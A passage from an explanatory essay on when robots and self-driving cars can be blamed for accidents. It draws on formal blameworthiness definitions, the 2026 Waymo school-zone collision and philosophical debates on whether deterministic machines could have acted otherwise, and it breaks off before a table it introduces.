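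| Change to the story | Part that changes | Could the car have prevented the collision? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A low trailer replaces the truck, and the sensors register her over the top of it | Detection | Yes, if the software also predicts that she will cross |
| The sensors register her, but the software takes her for a signpost | Foresight | Not by reacting to her, since it expects a signpost to stay put |
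| The car approaches at a much lower speed | Time | Yes, by braking |
| She appears far enough ahead, but the brakes fail without warning | Effective action | Not by braking |

We can vary obligation by adding a delivery robot on the pavement nearby. It detects the woman walking towards the road and has the capacity to prevent the collision by sounding its horn, which would stop her. But nobody has given it the job of guarding pedestrians, so most people would probably not blame it for staying silent. The car is obligated to prevent the collision simply because it is driving on a public road.

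Speed deserves a closer look. A car that travels at speed v, takes time t to react and then slows at a constant rate a needs this distance to stop:

v × t + v² / 2a

Suppose the woman appears 10 metres ahead, and the car reacts in 0.2 seconds and then slows by 7 metres per second every second. These numbers are invented. At 50 km/h, the car needs 16.6 metres to stop, so it hits her at about 34 km/h. At 30 km/h, it needs only 6.6 metres and stops before reaching her. The car could have stopped in time from any speed up to about 37 km/h.

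So whether the car could have prevented the collision depends on which moment we consider. Once the pedestrian has appeared in front of a car doing 50 km/h, braking cannot save her. Five seconds earlier, the car could not have detected her, but it could have detected the truck, foreseen that someone might walk out from behind it, and slowed down. Foresight can therefore partly make up for a failure of detection, which is why driving instructors tell learners to slow down beside parked vehicles.

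Swerving into the open space on the left could have prevented this collision, so it is not strictly true that the car had no effective action. But swerving might have harmed other people.

### Measuring blameworthiness

Two computer scientists' and cognitive scientists' tools, probability and cost, can express that difference. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define an agent's degree of blameworthiness for an outcome as a number from 0 to 1. They start with a probability distribution over the ways things might stand before the agent acts. This gives a probability that the outcome φ will follow if the agent performs the action a, and another if it performs some alternative a′. The difference between the two is δ:

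δ(a, a′, φ) = max(0, Pr(φ if a) − Pr(φ if a′))

If the alternative would have been no better, δ is 0. The next step reduces δ if the alternative would have cost the agent more, where c(a) is the expected cost of an action:

db(a, a′, φ) = δ(a, a′, φ) × [N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)] / N

N can be any number larger than the cost of the most expensive action. It determines how much cost reduces blame, and when N is very large, cost hardly reduces it. The agent's overall degree of blameworthiness is the highest value of db across all the alternatives.

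Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner motivate the cost term with an example in which Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Bob did nothing, and Tom died. Saving Tom would have lowered the probability of his death from 1 to 0, but people do not usually blame someone for not sacrificing their own life.

Now suppose that the delivery robot takes a crowded stretch of corridor at normal speed, with a 0.10 chance of hitting someone. Driving slowly would reduce the chance to 0.02 and cost 20 points in late deliveries. Stopping at each blind corner until the way is clear would reduce it to 0 and cost 70 points. If normal speed costs nothing, the results for two values of N are:

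| Alternative | δ | Degree with N = 100 | Degree with N = 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drive slowly | 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08 | 0.08 × 0.80 = 0.064 | 0.08 × 0.98 = 0.078 |
| Stop and wait | 0.10 − 0 = 0.10 | 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.030 | 0.10 × 0.93 = 0.093 |

With N at 100, the robot's degree of blameworthiness is 0.064, because driving slowly is the alternative that counts most against it. With N at 1,000, the degree is 0.093, and the alternative that counts most is stopping to wait. The formula has no separate term for how bad the outcome is, so a bruise and a death would give the same degree of blameworthiness if N stayed the same. But Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect N to depend on the situation, and a large N seems sensible when a collision could kill.

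The degree of 0.064 measures how much avoidable risk the robot took. It is low, even though the robot hit someone, because most trips at normal speed end without a collision. But the probability that slowing down would have prevented this collision is 0.08 / 0.10, or 80%, if slowing down never causes a collision that normal speed would have avoided. Someone who says "it could easily have prevented this" probably has the 80% in mind.

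The results also depend on whose probabilities go into the formula, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do not always use the agent's own. A man who has drunk several beers may believe he is unlikely to hit anyone while driving home. A doctor who has not read the warnings about a drug may believe it is safe for a patient with a heart condition. In the doctor's case, they would use the probabilities he would have had if he had read the warnings. Someone then has to decide what the agent ought to have known, so a formula that otherwise deals only with capacity also depends on a judgment about obligation. They also set aside whether anyone could have done otherwise in a deterministic world, a question that is harder to ignore for a machine running fixed software.

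*Blameworthiness in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Tao, 2018) gives an all-or-nothing definition of blameworthiness. A group of one or more agents is blamable for an outcome if it occurred and the group had a strategy to prevent it. In the paper's example, a man named Lopez did not lock up a gun. He could have prevented the death that followed by keeping the gun in a safe place.

A strategy here has to guarantee the result whatever the other agents do. Stopping and waiting would count, but driving slowly would not, because it leaves a 0.02 chance of a collision. The robot could have waited, so it is blamable, and it would still be blamable if waiting had held up every delivery in the hospital. If waiting were impossible, the robot would not be blamable at all, even though driving slowly would have removed most of the risk. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degrees of blameworthiness fit ordinary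 accidents better, because precautions usually reduce a danger without removing it.

*The Limits of Morality in Strategic Games* (Cao and Naumov, 2019) addresses the problem of cost by adding a limit, s. An agent is blamable at level s if it had a strategy to prevent the outcome at a cost of no more than s. The delivery robot is blamable at level 70 but not at level 20, so the hospital has to decide how much delay it can require of a robot for the sake of safety.

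A stranger standing at a safe can open it by entering the right combination, but it would be unfair to blame them for not doing so, because they don't know the combination. Naumov and Tao's *Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (2018) therefore adds that the agent must have known that it had a strategy and what the strategy was. In the case of the hidden pedestrian, braking two seconds earlier would have saved her, but the car is excused for braking late because it had no way of knowing that this was the moment to brake. It is not excused for its speed, because slowing down beside every parked truck would also have saved her, and a car can know that without knowing that she is there.

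Requiring knowledge can also excuse too much. The doctor who never read the warnings did not know how to prevent his patient's death, so he would not be to blame. A company could keep its robot free of blame by leaving out a sensor. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner avoid this by allowing blame to be judged by the probabilities the agent should have had.

### The collision in Santa Monica

Investigators of a real accident rarely know the probabilities these definitions require. A common substitute is a reference driver, a model of how a good human driver would have acted in the same situation. The robotaxi company Waymo (2022) has a model called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes always on the conflict"), which represents a driver who is never drunk, tired or distracted. In simulated crashes, NIEON prevented 62.5% of the collisions by braking or swerving and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. Waymo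 reported that its software consistently did better.

These simulations began with the vehicles already in conflict, so they tested how well a driver gets out of a conflict but not the separate skill of staying out of one. In an earlier study, Waymo found that its software prevented more than half of potentially avoidable fatal collisions without any urgent manoeuvre, for example by slowing down early to let another vehicle turn.

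The difference became important on 23 January 2026, when a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the events from the car's cameras and a school surveillance camera. According to its report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car dropped off a passenger in front of the school at about 8:30 in the morning, then turned left and drove north at 17 mph with nobody inside. Five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and ran across the road between it and a large Chevrolet Suburban in front. The Waymo car braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

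Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it touched her. According to Waymo's model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. A car moving at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy it has at 14 mph, so if these figures are right, the car's quick reaction probably spared her a worse injury. The impact speed is Waymo's own figure, and the NTSB's preliminary report does not give one.

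The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, considered the car's behaviour before the girl appeared. Five days after the collision, NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation into whether the car had "exercised appropriate caution", given that it was near a school at drop-off time, with children and a crossing guard nearby. The regulator planned to examine how Waymo intends its cars to behave in and around school zones, including whether they keep to the speed limit.

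Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on autonomous vehicle safety, made a similar objection. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he argues that it is unconvincing to call a crash unavoidable once one considers how a careful and competent driver would have responded to the risks of the place. He told Axios, for *Robot vs. human* (2026), that such a driver would have adjusted to the chaos of the school drop-off or taken another route, and so would never have needed a panic stop. He also noted that young drivers have faster reflexes than old ones, but old drivers have much better safety records.

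Some arithmetic with Waymo's figures supports him. Braking at a given rate over a given distance reduces the square of a car's speed by a fixed amount, whatever its starting speed. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph reduces the square by 17² − 6² = 253. At 15 mph the square is only 15² = 225, so a car braking equally hard from the same point would have stopped before it reached the girl. This rough calculation assumes that she would have appeared at the same distance. 15 mph was a plausible speed for that street, since the NTSB places the collision about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15-mph zone, in a stretch where the limit was 25 mph. The car was within the speed limit, but slightly more caution might have prevented the collision.

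Investigators have not settled the matter. The NTSB's preliminary report of 3 March 2026 did not determine a probable cause. A Reuters story in The Straits Times that November, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, mentioned NHTSA's investigation but reported no outcome.

### What a careful driver would do and what the machine could do

It can be true that a careful driver would have avoided a violation even if a particular self-driving car could not have, and vice versa. The claim about a careful driver mostly concerns obligation, because it sets a standard for how well anyone ought to drive past a school. Whether the car could have avoided the violation is a matter of capacity, which depends on that car's sensors, software and brakes.

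If a careful driver would have stopped in time, a human driver who did not stop probably could have, because human drivers have roughly the same eyesight and reaction times. This inference is much weaker for a machine. A car with sensors on every side and very short reaction times can avoid some collisions that no human could. If a passing software error causes it to hit someone in such a case, the collision was preventable, even though we would excuse an attentive human for it. In other cases, a careful driver can easily avoid a collision that the machine cannot. A driver who sees a ball roll into the road expects a child to follow, but a car whose software has never linked the two will drive on.

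So Waymo's comparison shows at most that a human in the same position, at the same speed, would have done worse. Neither it nor Koopman's argument settles whether the car could have avoided the girl. The car could have done so only if its software was able to recognise a school drop-off and slow down for it. If the software had that ability but did not use it, the car could have prevented the collision in a fairly ordinary sense. If nobody had built the ability in, the car did as well as its software allowed, and Koopman's criticism applies to the people who decided how it should drive near schools.

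Robots clearly have the capacity to prevent accidents in many situations, which is one of the capacities that Komatsu and colleagues list for blame. A car that detects a child and quickly brakes hard can do all four things that make up capacity, even if this time it didn't have enough distance to stop.

### Faults that only the makers can remove

Suppose the delivery robot runs into a patient in a wheelchair because its training images contained no wheelchairs. Its cameras registered the shape, but its software classified it as furniture and predicted it would stay still. The brakes worked and there was plenty of time to use them, so in a purely physical sense, the robot could have stopped.

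Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula gives different answers here depending on which probabilities are used. With the robot's own probabilities, braking would have made no difference to the chance of hitting a person, because the robot assigned zero probability to a person being there, so its degree of blameworthiness is 0. With the probabilities it should have had, braking would have made nearly all the difference, and the degree is close to 1. But the doctor's beliefs were corrected because he could have read the warnings and was too lazy to. The robot had no comparable opportunity to learn about wheelchairs, whereas its makers could have tested it with one. It is therefore more reasonable to use the robot's own probabilities for the robot and the corrected ones for the makers, and to conclude that only the makers could have prevented the collision.

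This conclusion does not extend to every fault in a robot's training. Some robots can tell when they are unsure what they have detected. If such a robot can slow down for anything it does not recognise, it can prevent the collision without knowing what a wheelchair is, and a failure to slow down is its own. Similarly, a robot that learns on the job might well have prevented its fifth collision with a wheelchair, even though it could not have prevented its first.

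A robot can also ask for help, although it then depends on the answer. In Austin, Texas, in January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that the car asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Nobody was hurt. The car had the physical capacity to wait and had already begun to do so, but its capacity to recognise the danger depended partly on a person, who gave the wrong answer.

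Makers do not always know how to remove a fault. In December 2025, Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles because they could pass stopped school buses after first slowing or stopping. The company said it had finished installing a software update to fix this in November 2025. The Straits Times reports that most of the known violations came afterwards, and that NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update had worked. Waymo said that it had improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March. A company that cannot yet correct a fault may still be able to prevent violations in another way, such as by keeping its cars away from school bus routes at the start and end of the school day.

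Sometimes one party knows about a fault but only another can act on it. In *Duty to Warn in Strategic Games*, Naumov and Tao (2019) define a second-order form of blameworthiness for cases in which one group knew how another could have prevented an outcome. If the robot's makers knew that it could not recognise wheelchairs, they also knew that the hospital could have prevented the collision by keeping the robot out of the corridors that wheelchair users take. The hospital could easily have done this, but it did not know that it needed to. The makers are then open to blame for failing to warn the hospital, even if they could not have retrained the robot in time.

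## "Could have acted otherwise" when the agent is a machine

A delivery robot that detects a patient in time and has working brakes could have stopped, at least as engineers and accident investigators use the word "could". An old argument about free will, applied to machines, denies that this is enough for blame:

1. An agent is to blame for what it did only if it could have acted otherwise.
2. A robot's program, internal state and input together fix what it does.
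3. If these things fix what a robot does, it could not have acted otherwise.
4. Therefore, no robot is to blame for anything it did.

The conclusion is normative. People may go on blaming robots, but if the argument is sound, their blame is never apt, however good the robots' sensors and brakes are.

### Fixed programs and random numbers

Program, state and input can fix a robot's behaviour even when its software uses random numbers, as the software of many robots does. A language model usually picks each word by a weighted random draw from likely candidates, and many motion planners try out randomly generated paths. Most of these numbers are pseudorandom, which means that a formula computes them from a starting number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. With pseudorandom numbers, program, state and input still fix behaviour if the seed counts as part of the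 robot's state.

A robot's behaviour may not be fixed in advance if the robot takes its random numbers from physical noise, such as the heat in a circuit, and nothing settles that noise beforehand. This does little to answer the objection, because the robot controls the noise no more than it controls its program, and the objector can add the noise to the list of things that fix its behaviour. So the argument depends mostly on what "could have acted otherwise" means.

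### Three meanings of "could"

On the exact-replay reading, a robot could have acted otherwise only if it might have done something else with the same program, the same state and the same input. A deterministic machine never meets this standard, because its state and input always determine what it does next.

On the conditional reading, a robot could have acted otherwise if it would have done so had it chosen or judged differently. This reading comes from the conditional analysis of ability. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* entry, an agent has the ability to do something if and only if it would do it if it tried. Deterministic robots often meet this standard. For example, the robot would have braked if the detector had reported a patient.

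The standard counterexample to the conditional analysis is a person who cannot make the relevant choice. A woman with severe agoraphobia has healthy legs and an unlocked front door, so she would walk outside if she chose to. But if her disorder makes it impossible for her to choose that, it seems wrong to say that she could have gone out. The analysis implies that she could have, because it requires only that the action would follow from the choice, whether or not the agent could have made that choice.

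On the general-ability reading, an agent could have acted otherwise if it shows an ability to do so across similar situations. According to the *Abilities* entry, a trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racket still has the general ability to serve. At the service line with a racket and ball, she also has the specific ability, because she has everything she needs to serve. Some philosophers explain abilities as dispositions, like the fragility of a glass that never breaks. Vetter and Jaster (2017) argue in *Dispositional accounts of abilities* that this approach inherits some of the problems of the conditional analysis.

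### One collision, replayed four ways

Suppose the delivery robot hits a patient in a striped gown standing in front of a striped curtain. Its detector rated the shape as 49% likely to be a person, and its planner brakes for anything rated at 50% or more. The light was good, the brakes worked, and there was plenty of room to stop.

The engineers have a complete record of the robot's state, so they rerun the collision in a simulator 1,000 times under each of four conditions. They do the same for another robot that hit a patient in a wheelchair because its training images contained no wheelchairs. The numbers are invented.

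| What the engineers change | Collisions with the patient in the striped gown | Collisions with the patient in the wheelchair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (same random seed) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The random seed | 962 | 958 |
| The detector's output, which they set to "person" | 0 | 0 |
| Small details, such as the patient's position and clothes | 41 | 987 |

With the same seed, both robots hit the patient every time. Any other deterministic robot would also repeat what it did, so on the exact-replay reading, no deterministic robot could have acted otherwise, however good or bad it is.

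With a new seed, a few runs end without a collision because the planner generates candidate paths at random and occasionally one curves around the patient. The detector's uncertainty about her is unchanged, and nothing that the robot detected, judged or aimed at determines whether it hits her. Random sampling therefore adds variation without adding control. In an extreme case, the engineers could wire the brakes to a Geiger counter so that radioactive decay sometimes stopped the robot. If decay is truly undetermined, the robot could then have acted otherwise even on the exact-replay reading, but it would be strange to blame it for that reason. Randomness can be useful to a robot that already has control. For example, a planner may generate 50 random paths and reject every path that passes too close to a person, but the control comes from rejecting those paths.

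Both robots brake when the engineers set the detector's output to "person", so on the conditional reading, both could have stopped. The second robot raises the same problem as the woman with agoraphobia. It would have braked if its detector had output "person", but almost nothing about a patient in a wheelchair could have produced that output.

The two robots behave differently when small details change. The first nearly always stops, so it has the general ability to avoid patients and failed on an unlucky occasion, as an attentive nurse might overlook someone. The second lacks that ability when wheelchairs are involved.

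This test depends on which changes count as small. If every patient on the ward wears a striped gown and every bed has a striped curtain, a fair set of similar situations would contain many more stripes, and the first robot would do much worse. To choose the set, someone has to decide what a robot in that job ought to be able to handle. Judgments about people's abilities depend on a similar choice, such as whether "can drive" means on country lanes or over icy mountain passes.

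### What a deterministic robot can do but won't

McCarthy (2000), a founder of artificial intelligence, gave "can" a precise meaning for deterministic machines. He modeled the world as a system of connected automata that change state by fixed rules and send each other signals. To find out what one automaton can bring about, we imagine disconnecting its outputs and feeding any signals we like into the rest of the system. The automaton can bring about a result if some sequence of signals would produce it, whatever signals the automaton will actually send.

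In his example, three automata all start in state 0. The state of automaton 2, written a₂, changes by this rule:

a₂(t + 1) = a₂(t) + s₁(t) + 2s₃(t)

Here s₁ and s₃ are the signals from automata 1 and 3. Their own rules make them send 2 and 0 at the start, so a₂ goes from 0 to 2. Since a₂ can never decrease, it will never be 1. But automaton 1 *can* put automaton 2 in state 1, because a signal of 1 would have given 0 + 1 + 0 = 1. Automaton 3 cannot, because a₂ becomes at least 2 whatever it sends. McCarthy describes automaton 1's position as "I can, but I won't." The system is deterministic, but there is still a real difference between what automata 1 and 3 can do.

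Whether an agent could have acted otherwise depends on where we disconnect it. In McCarthy's example, if we cut a person off at the joints, he can jump over a building, since some sequence of joint movements would get him over it. If we cut at the nerves that drive the muscles, he cannot do that, but he can ride a unicycle without having learned how. If we cut at an imagined organ of will, which makes decisions that the rest of the brain carries out using what it knows, he cannot dial the President's secret telephone number because he does not know it. McCarthy considers all these notions of "can" useful and thinks we should not look for a single best one.

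For blame, a cut that takes the agent's knowledge into account seems best. If we place the cut at the wheels, both delivery robots could have avoided the patient. If we place it at the point of decision and hold fixed the information each robot had, the robots differ. The first had rated the shape as 49% likely to be a person, so slowing down was possible and sensible. The second took the shape for furniture and had no information that favoured slowing down.

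A robot can have options without choosing between them. McCarthy (2002), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, describes choice as a comparison of consequences. With two actions, a₁ and a₂, available in a situation s, the rule is:

Choose(a₁, a₂, s) = a₁ if the agent prefers Result(a₁, s) to Result(a₂, s), and otherwise a₂

The agent works out a future for each action, although only one of these futures will happen. It chooses one action deterministically, but to do so it needs a theory in which both are possible. McCarthy adds that making the results probabilistic would not change the nature of this choice.

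Behaviour alone does not show whether a machine chooses in this sense. A noughts-and-crosses program that compares the consequences of its moves does choose, but a program that looks up every position in a table could play the same moves without choosing. McCarthy proposed an experiment to tell the difference in apes. An ape pushes a prize off either side of a shelf, and the prize bounces off six baffles towards the ape or a rival. Each baffle has two settings, which gives 64 arrangements. If the ape learned on 32 of them and then got the other 32 right without trial and error, it would be reasonable to conclude that it could predict the bounces. Engineers could similarly test a robot in situations that its training did not cover.

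A hospital robot's emergency brake that fires whenever something comes within half a metre resembles a blink, which McCarthy does not count as an exercise of free will, but a planner that compares the delay from slowing down with the risk of hitting someone around the corner makes a choice.

McCarthy's account weakens the inference from "its program fixes what it does" to "it could not have acted otherwise", but it does not show that robots deserve blame. He thought praise and blame needed more structure than his theory contained, and he did not know whether all praise or blame for robots is artificial.

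### Why exact replays matter so little

In *I could not have Done Otherwise*, Dennett (1984) challenged his colleagues to name anyone who withholds a judgment of responsibility until they know whether the agent could have done otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) illustrates a related argument with a man whose neighbour picked up his mail while he was on holiday. It would be absurd for him to wait for physicists to settle whether the world is deterministic before feeling grateful.

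Somebody who favours the exact-replay reading can reply that people take the answer for granted and so do not raise the question. Perhaps Kevin assumes that determinism is false. Ordinary habits therefore do not settle the matter.

The replays give a further reason to doubt that the exact-replay reading is useful. The hospital wants to know whether the robot will hit the next patient. The runs with small changes help to answer that, but the exact replay does not, because the hospital will never again face exactly the same patient with the robot in the same state. An incompatibilist, who believes that determinism rules out free will or responsibility, can fairly reply that this explains how to decide which robots to repair but not which ones deserve blame. The two sides really disagree on this point.

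### List's three conditions

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, agrees that free will requires alternatives and tries to show that a system running deterministic code can have them. He sets three conditions, which he takes to be jointly necessary and sufficient:

- **Intentional agency:** the system acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities:** it has different courses of action open to it.
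- **Causal control:** its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

Whether a deterministic robot could have acted otherwise depends on the level at which one describes it. Given the exact state of every circuit, it has only one possible next step. But a description such as "it has detected a patient and is late with a delivery" fits many exact states. Some of these lead to braking and others to a detour, so both actions are possible relative to that description. List holds that free will depends on possibilities at this higher level because choices are explained at that level.

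A tumbling die poses a problem for this idea. The description "it is in the air" leaves six results open, even if the die's exact motion allows only one, yet nobody thinks the die chooses. List accepts that his point about levels holds for systems of all kinds. The die fails the other two conditions because it has no goals and no control, so his account depends heavily on those conditions to exclude such systems.

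Under his test for causal control, a state makes the difference to an action if the agent would not have acted that way without the state, and would also have acted that way with it in other, similar circumstances. In the invented replays, the output "person" meets both conditions because the robot brakes reliably with it and does not brake without it. A lucky seed fails the second condition, since the same seed would rarely save a patient standing somewhere else. In a real experiment, *LangForce*, the instructions given to a robot model failed the first condition, since hiding them hardly lowered its success rate.

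List holds that a free choice can be predictable. He dislikes alcohol, so his friends can predict that he will order a soft drink at a restaurant, but the choice is still up to him. Likewise, a robot that always brakes for patients is highly predictable because it has control over what it does.

McCarthy credits a chess program with a minimal kind of free will because it considers alternatives. List credits it with none, because its moves can be explained just as well as the steps of a mechanical system. He thinks we should attribute free will only where treating a system as a choosing agent explains its behaviour clearly better. For List, a good explanation is evidence of free will, so whether a robot has it does not depend on how well engineers understand the robot. If engineers later found a simpler explanation that left out choice, they would have learned that the robot probably never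 had free will.

List leaves open whether any current system meets his conditions. Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, argues that some do. He considers agents that combine a language model with memory and planning to set their own goals, turn them into plans and adjust their tactics to feedback. His examples are Voyager, which plays Minecraft, and Spitenik, a fictional drone. He concludes that both have "functional" free will, meaning that we cannot make sense of what they do without assuming that they have goals, real alternatives and control. Because Spitenik is fictional, it can show only what a machine might be like. The case for Voyager would be stronger if someone changed its goals and plans from outside and found that its actions changed to match.

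*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that List's conditions describe only functional autonomy, the flexible pursuit of fixed goals without human intervention. It argues that real free will also requires the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in light of values, which requires consciousness and emotions such as guilt. It adds that moral responsibility requires sensitivity to norms as well. The paper also raises the concern that a company whose robot had free will in List's sense could say that the system, not the company, made the decision.

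Part of this criticism misreads List. He says that moral responsibility requires a capacity for moral thought as well as free will. His condition of causal control also requires that higher-level states have causal effects, which the critics say he denies. Their demand that an agent be able to revise its goals is more serious, but it concerns autonomy, or whether the robot's choices are its own. A robot that cannot reconsider why it delivers medicines may still have been able to avoid a patient. The company's excuse would fail in any case, because a robot's having alternatives does not mean that the company had none.

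### Does blame require alternatives at all?

The claim that an agent is to blame only if it could have acted otherwise is a version of the principle of alternative possibilities. For most of the history of philosophy, nearly everyone took it for granted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports it with the example of Kurt, who steals a colleague's lunch. We blame him until we learn that a neurological disorder compelled him to do it.

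Another argument that blame requires the ability to act otherwise uses the principle that "ought" implies "can". If Kristin is to blame for robbing a bank, she ought not to have robbed it. If she ought not to have robbed it, she could have refrained. So if she is to blame, she could have refrained. A blamed agent can also ask its critics what it should have done instead, and if there is no answer, blame seems out of place.

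In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) offered a counterexample to the claim that people are responsible only if they could have done otherwise. A man named Black wants Jones to perform a certain action and is ready to force him, but only if Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides on his own to do what Black wants, so Black never steps in. Jones could not have done otherwise, but he seems just as responsible as he would have been without Black. Frankfurt noted that a programmed machine could take Black's place.

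A robot can take Jones's place. Suppose somebody hides a device in the delivery robot that monitors its planner and would make it choose the short cut through the isolation room if it were about to choose the corridor. The planner chooses the short cut anyway to save time, so the device does nothing. The robot could not have avoided going through the room, but if it would have been to blame without the device, it is hard to see how an idle device could excuse it. Frankfurt proposed a weaker principle, that an agent is not responsible if it acted *only because* it could not have done otherwise. This principle does not excuse the robot, because the device played no part in its choice.

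The main reply to Frankfurt is a dilemma. The device needs an earlier sign of what the planner will choose. If the sign does not guarantee the choice, the planner might still have chosen the corridor, so the robot had an alternative. If the sign does guarantee the choice, the choice was already determined, and anyone who thinks determinism rules out blame will deny that the robot was to blame.

Frankfurt's defenders have designed cases to escape the dilemma. In one by Derk Pereboom, Joe is considering cheating on his taxes, and he could decide against it only if a strong moral reason occurred to him. Nothing determines whether one will. A hidden device would make him cheat if it detected such a reason, but none occurs to him, and he cheats on his own. Joe seems responsible even though he could not have chosen otherwise and no prior sign guaranteed his choice. Critics dispute this case too.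 The case is also hard to adapt to a deterministic robot, because the robot's earlier state always determines which reasons its planner will consider. The robot version can therefore persuade only people who already accept that a deterministic agent might be to blame.

Another reply is that the idle device leaves the robot's general abilities intact. The software that compares routes still works normally, and it can choose the corridor in similar situations without the device. Kadri Vihvelin, a philosopher who believes free will is compatible with determinism, argues in *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* that Frankfurt's stories should not change the minds of people who accept the principle.

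Even if Frankfurt is right about actions such as taking the short cut, accidents may be different. Suppose the robot fails to recognise the patient in the striped gown and hits her, but its brakes had also failed without warning, so recognising her would not have prevented the collision. We might fault the robot for its poor detection, but it seems wrong to blame it for the collision. Blame for an unintended harm appears to require that the agent could have prevented *that harm*, and Komatsu and colleagues use the requirement only in this way for unintentional violations.

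### If the incompatibilists are right

According to the best-known argument for incompatibilism, if determinism is true, everything an agent does follows from the distant past and the laws of nature. Nobody has power over those, so nobody can avoid what follows from them. The argument is especially vivid for a robot because engineers can print out its program and log.

A related argument, the Direct Argument, does not rely on the principle of alternative possibilities, so it would hold even if Frankfurt had refuted that principle. A robot is not responsible for its program, initial state or input. Its behaviour is an inevitable consequence of these, so by this argument it is not responsible for its behaviour either.

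Neither McCarthy nor List refutes these arguments. Incompatibilists can grant that the robot has general abilities and chooses by comparing consequences, and still insist that blame requires an alternative that was open in the actual circumstances. Theirs is not a fringe view, since a large minority of professional philosophers did not describe themselves as compatibilists in a survey List cites, though almost 60% did.

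But these arguments apply equally to humans if human brains are deterministic. A nurse who carelessly leaves a trolley in front of a fire exit would not be to blame, because her genes, her upbringing and the scene in front of her determined what she did, just as the program, the state and the input determine what a robot does. So the objection gives no reason to blame deterministic humans while excusing deterministic robots.

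An incompatibilist can still consistently blame the nurse and excuse the robot by holding that her choices are undetermined and the robot's are not. Some randomness in her brain would not be enough, since a new random seed gave the robot no control over whether it hit the patient. Her choices would have to be both undetermined and under her control. Philosophers have not settled whether human choices are like that, but engineers can often establish that a robot's software is deterministic.

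### The ability that blame for accidents requires

For preventable accidents, the general-ability reading comes closest to what blame needs, but the robot must also have been able to use its ability at the time. The exact-replay reading would excuse every deterministic agent, and the conditional reading would imply that the robot could have prevented the collision with the wheelchair. General ability alone would also count against a robot whose camera somebody had just covered with a towel. Like the tennis player without a racket, that robot still has the ability but can't use it.

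On the normative reading, an agent can be blamed for an accident only if it was able to detect and respond to dangers of that kind across similar situations and had an opportunity to use that ability in this case. The robot that hit the patient in the striped gown had both the ability and the opportunity. The opportunity may also come earlier than the accident. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tom becomes violent when drunk and cannot then stop himself from punching someone, but he could have stayed sober. Likewise, a car that is going too fast to stop may have had a good opportunity to slow down five seconds earlier.

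This requirement resembles John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of responsibility. They hold fixed the process that produced an action and consider whether it would respond to different reasons in other situations. Engineers run a limited version of that test when they change the details of a collision and keep the software the same. Fischer and Ravizza intended their account to work even if Frankfurt is right and the agent had no alternative in the actual case.

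Some current systems have the required ability within a limited range. Waymo's results in simulated crashes are evidence that its cars have a general ability to avoid collisions. Gemini Robotics ER 2's high score at detecting nearby people is similar evidence, although an average does not show whether the model had a fair opportunity to detect the person in any of the cases it missed.

Some systems lack the ability to act otherwise. Before researchers improved it, the robot model π0.5 nearly always failed when an instruction excluded something, such as the red cup, so it could hardly have respected the exclusion in any sense that matters for blame. If the improved model picks up the red cup despite such an instruction, it may well have been able to do otherwise, even though its software is no less deterministic than before.

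## Weighing conflicting reasons in a dilemma

When the delivery robot runs into a patient in the corridor, blame depends on whether it could have stopped. Outside the isolation room, the robot clearly can either enter or stay out, but the room rule and the norm of urgent delivery require opposite actions. Komatsu and colleagues hold that blaming a robot for its choice in such a dilemma presupposes that it can weigh conflicting reasons and make a justifiable choice.

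### Why following the rules is not enough

Kasenberg and Scheutz, in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, the 2018 paper that describes their planning algorithm, define a norm conflict as two obligations that an agent cannot meet together:

O(φ) and O(ψ), but φ and ψ are not possible together

In standard logics of obligation, a single conflict makes every act obligatory. If the robot ought to enter and ought not to enter, then it ought to do both, which is a contradiction. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so the robot also ought to throw the drug down the lift shaft. Logicians call this normative explosion. They can prevent it by giving up some basic principle, such as "ought implies can", but the robot would still need a way to decide whether to enter.

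One way to weigh conflicting reasons is to rank them in a fixed order of priority. Under Asimov's laws, for example, a robot must obey orders unless obeying would harm a human being. If the hospital ranks the room rule above prompt delivery, the robot stays out however badly the patient needs the drug.

Another approach is to use a weighted sum of violations, as Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner does. A minor breach of an important norm can then be better than a serious breach of a less important one.

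Instead, a person would usually judge how strong each reason is in the particular case. The room rule exists to stop infections from spreading, so it matters a great deal if the patient has measles and the robot's next stop is a ward of newborn babies, but very little if the infection cleared up yesterday and nobody has taken down the sign.

These methods can give different answers. In each case below, the drug will certainly be late if the robot stays out.

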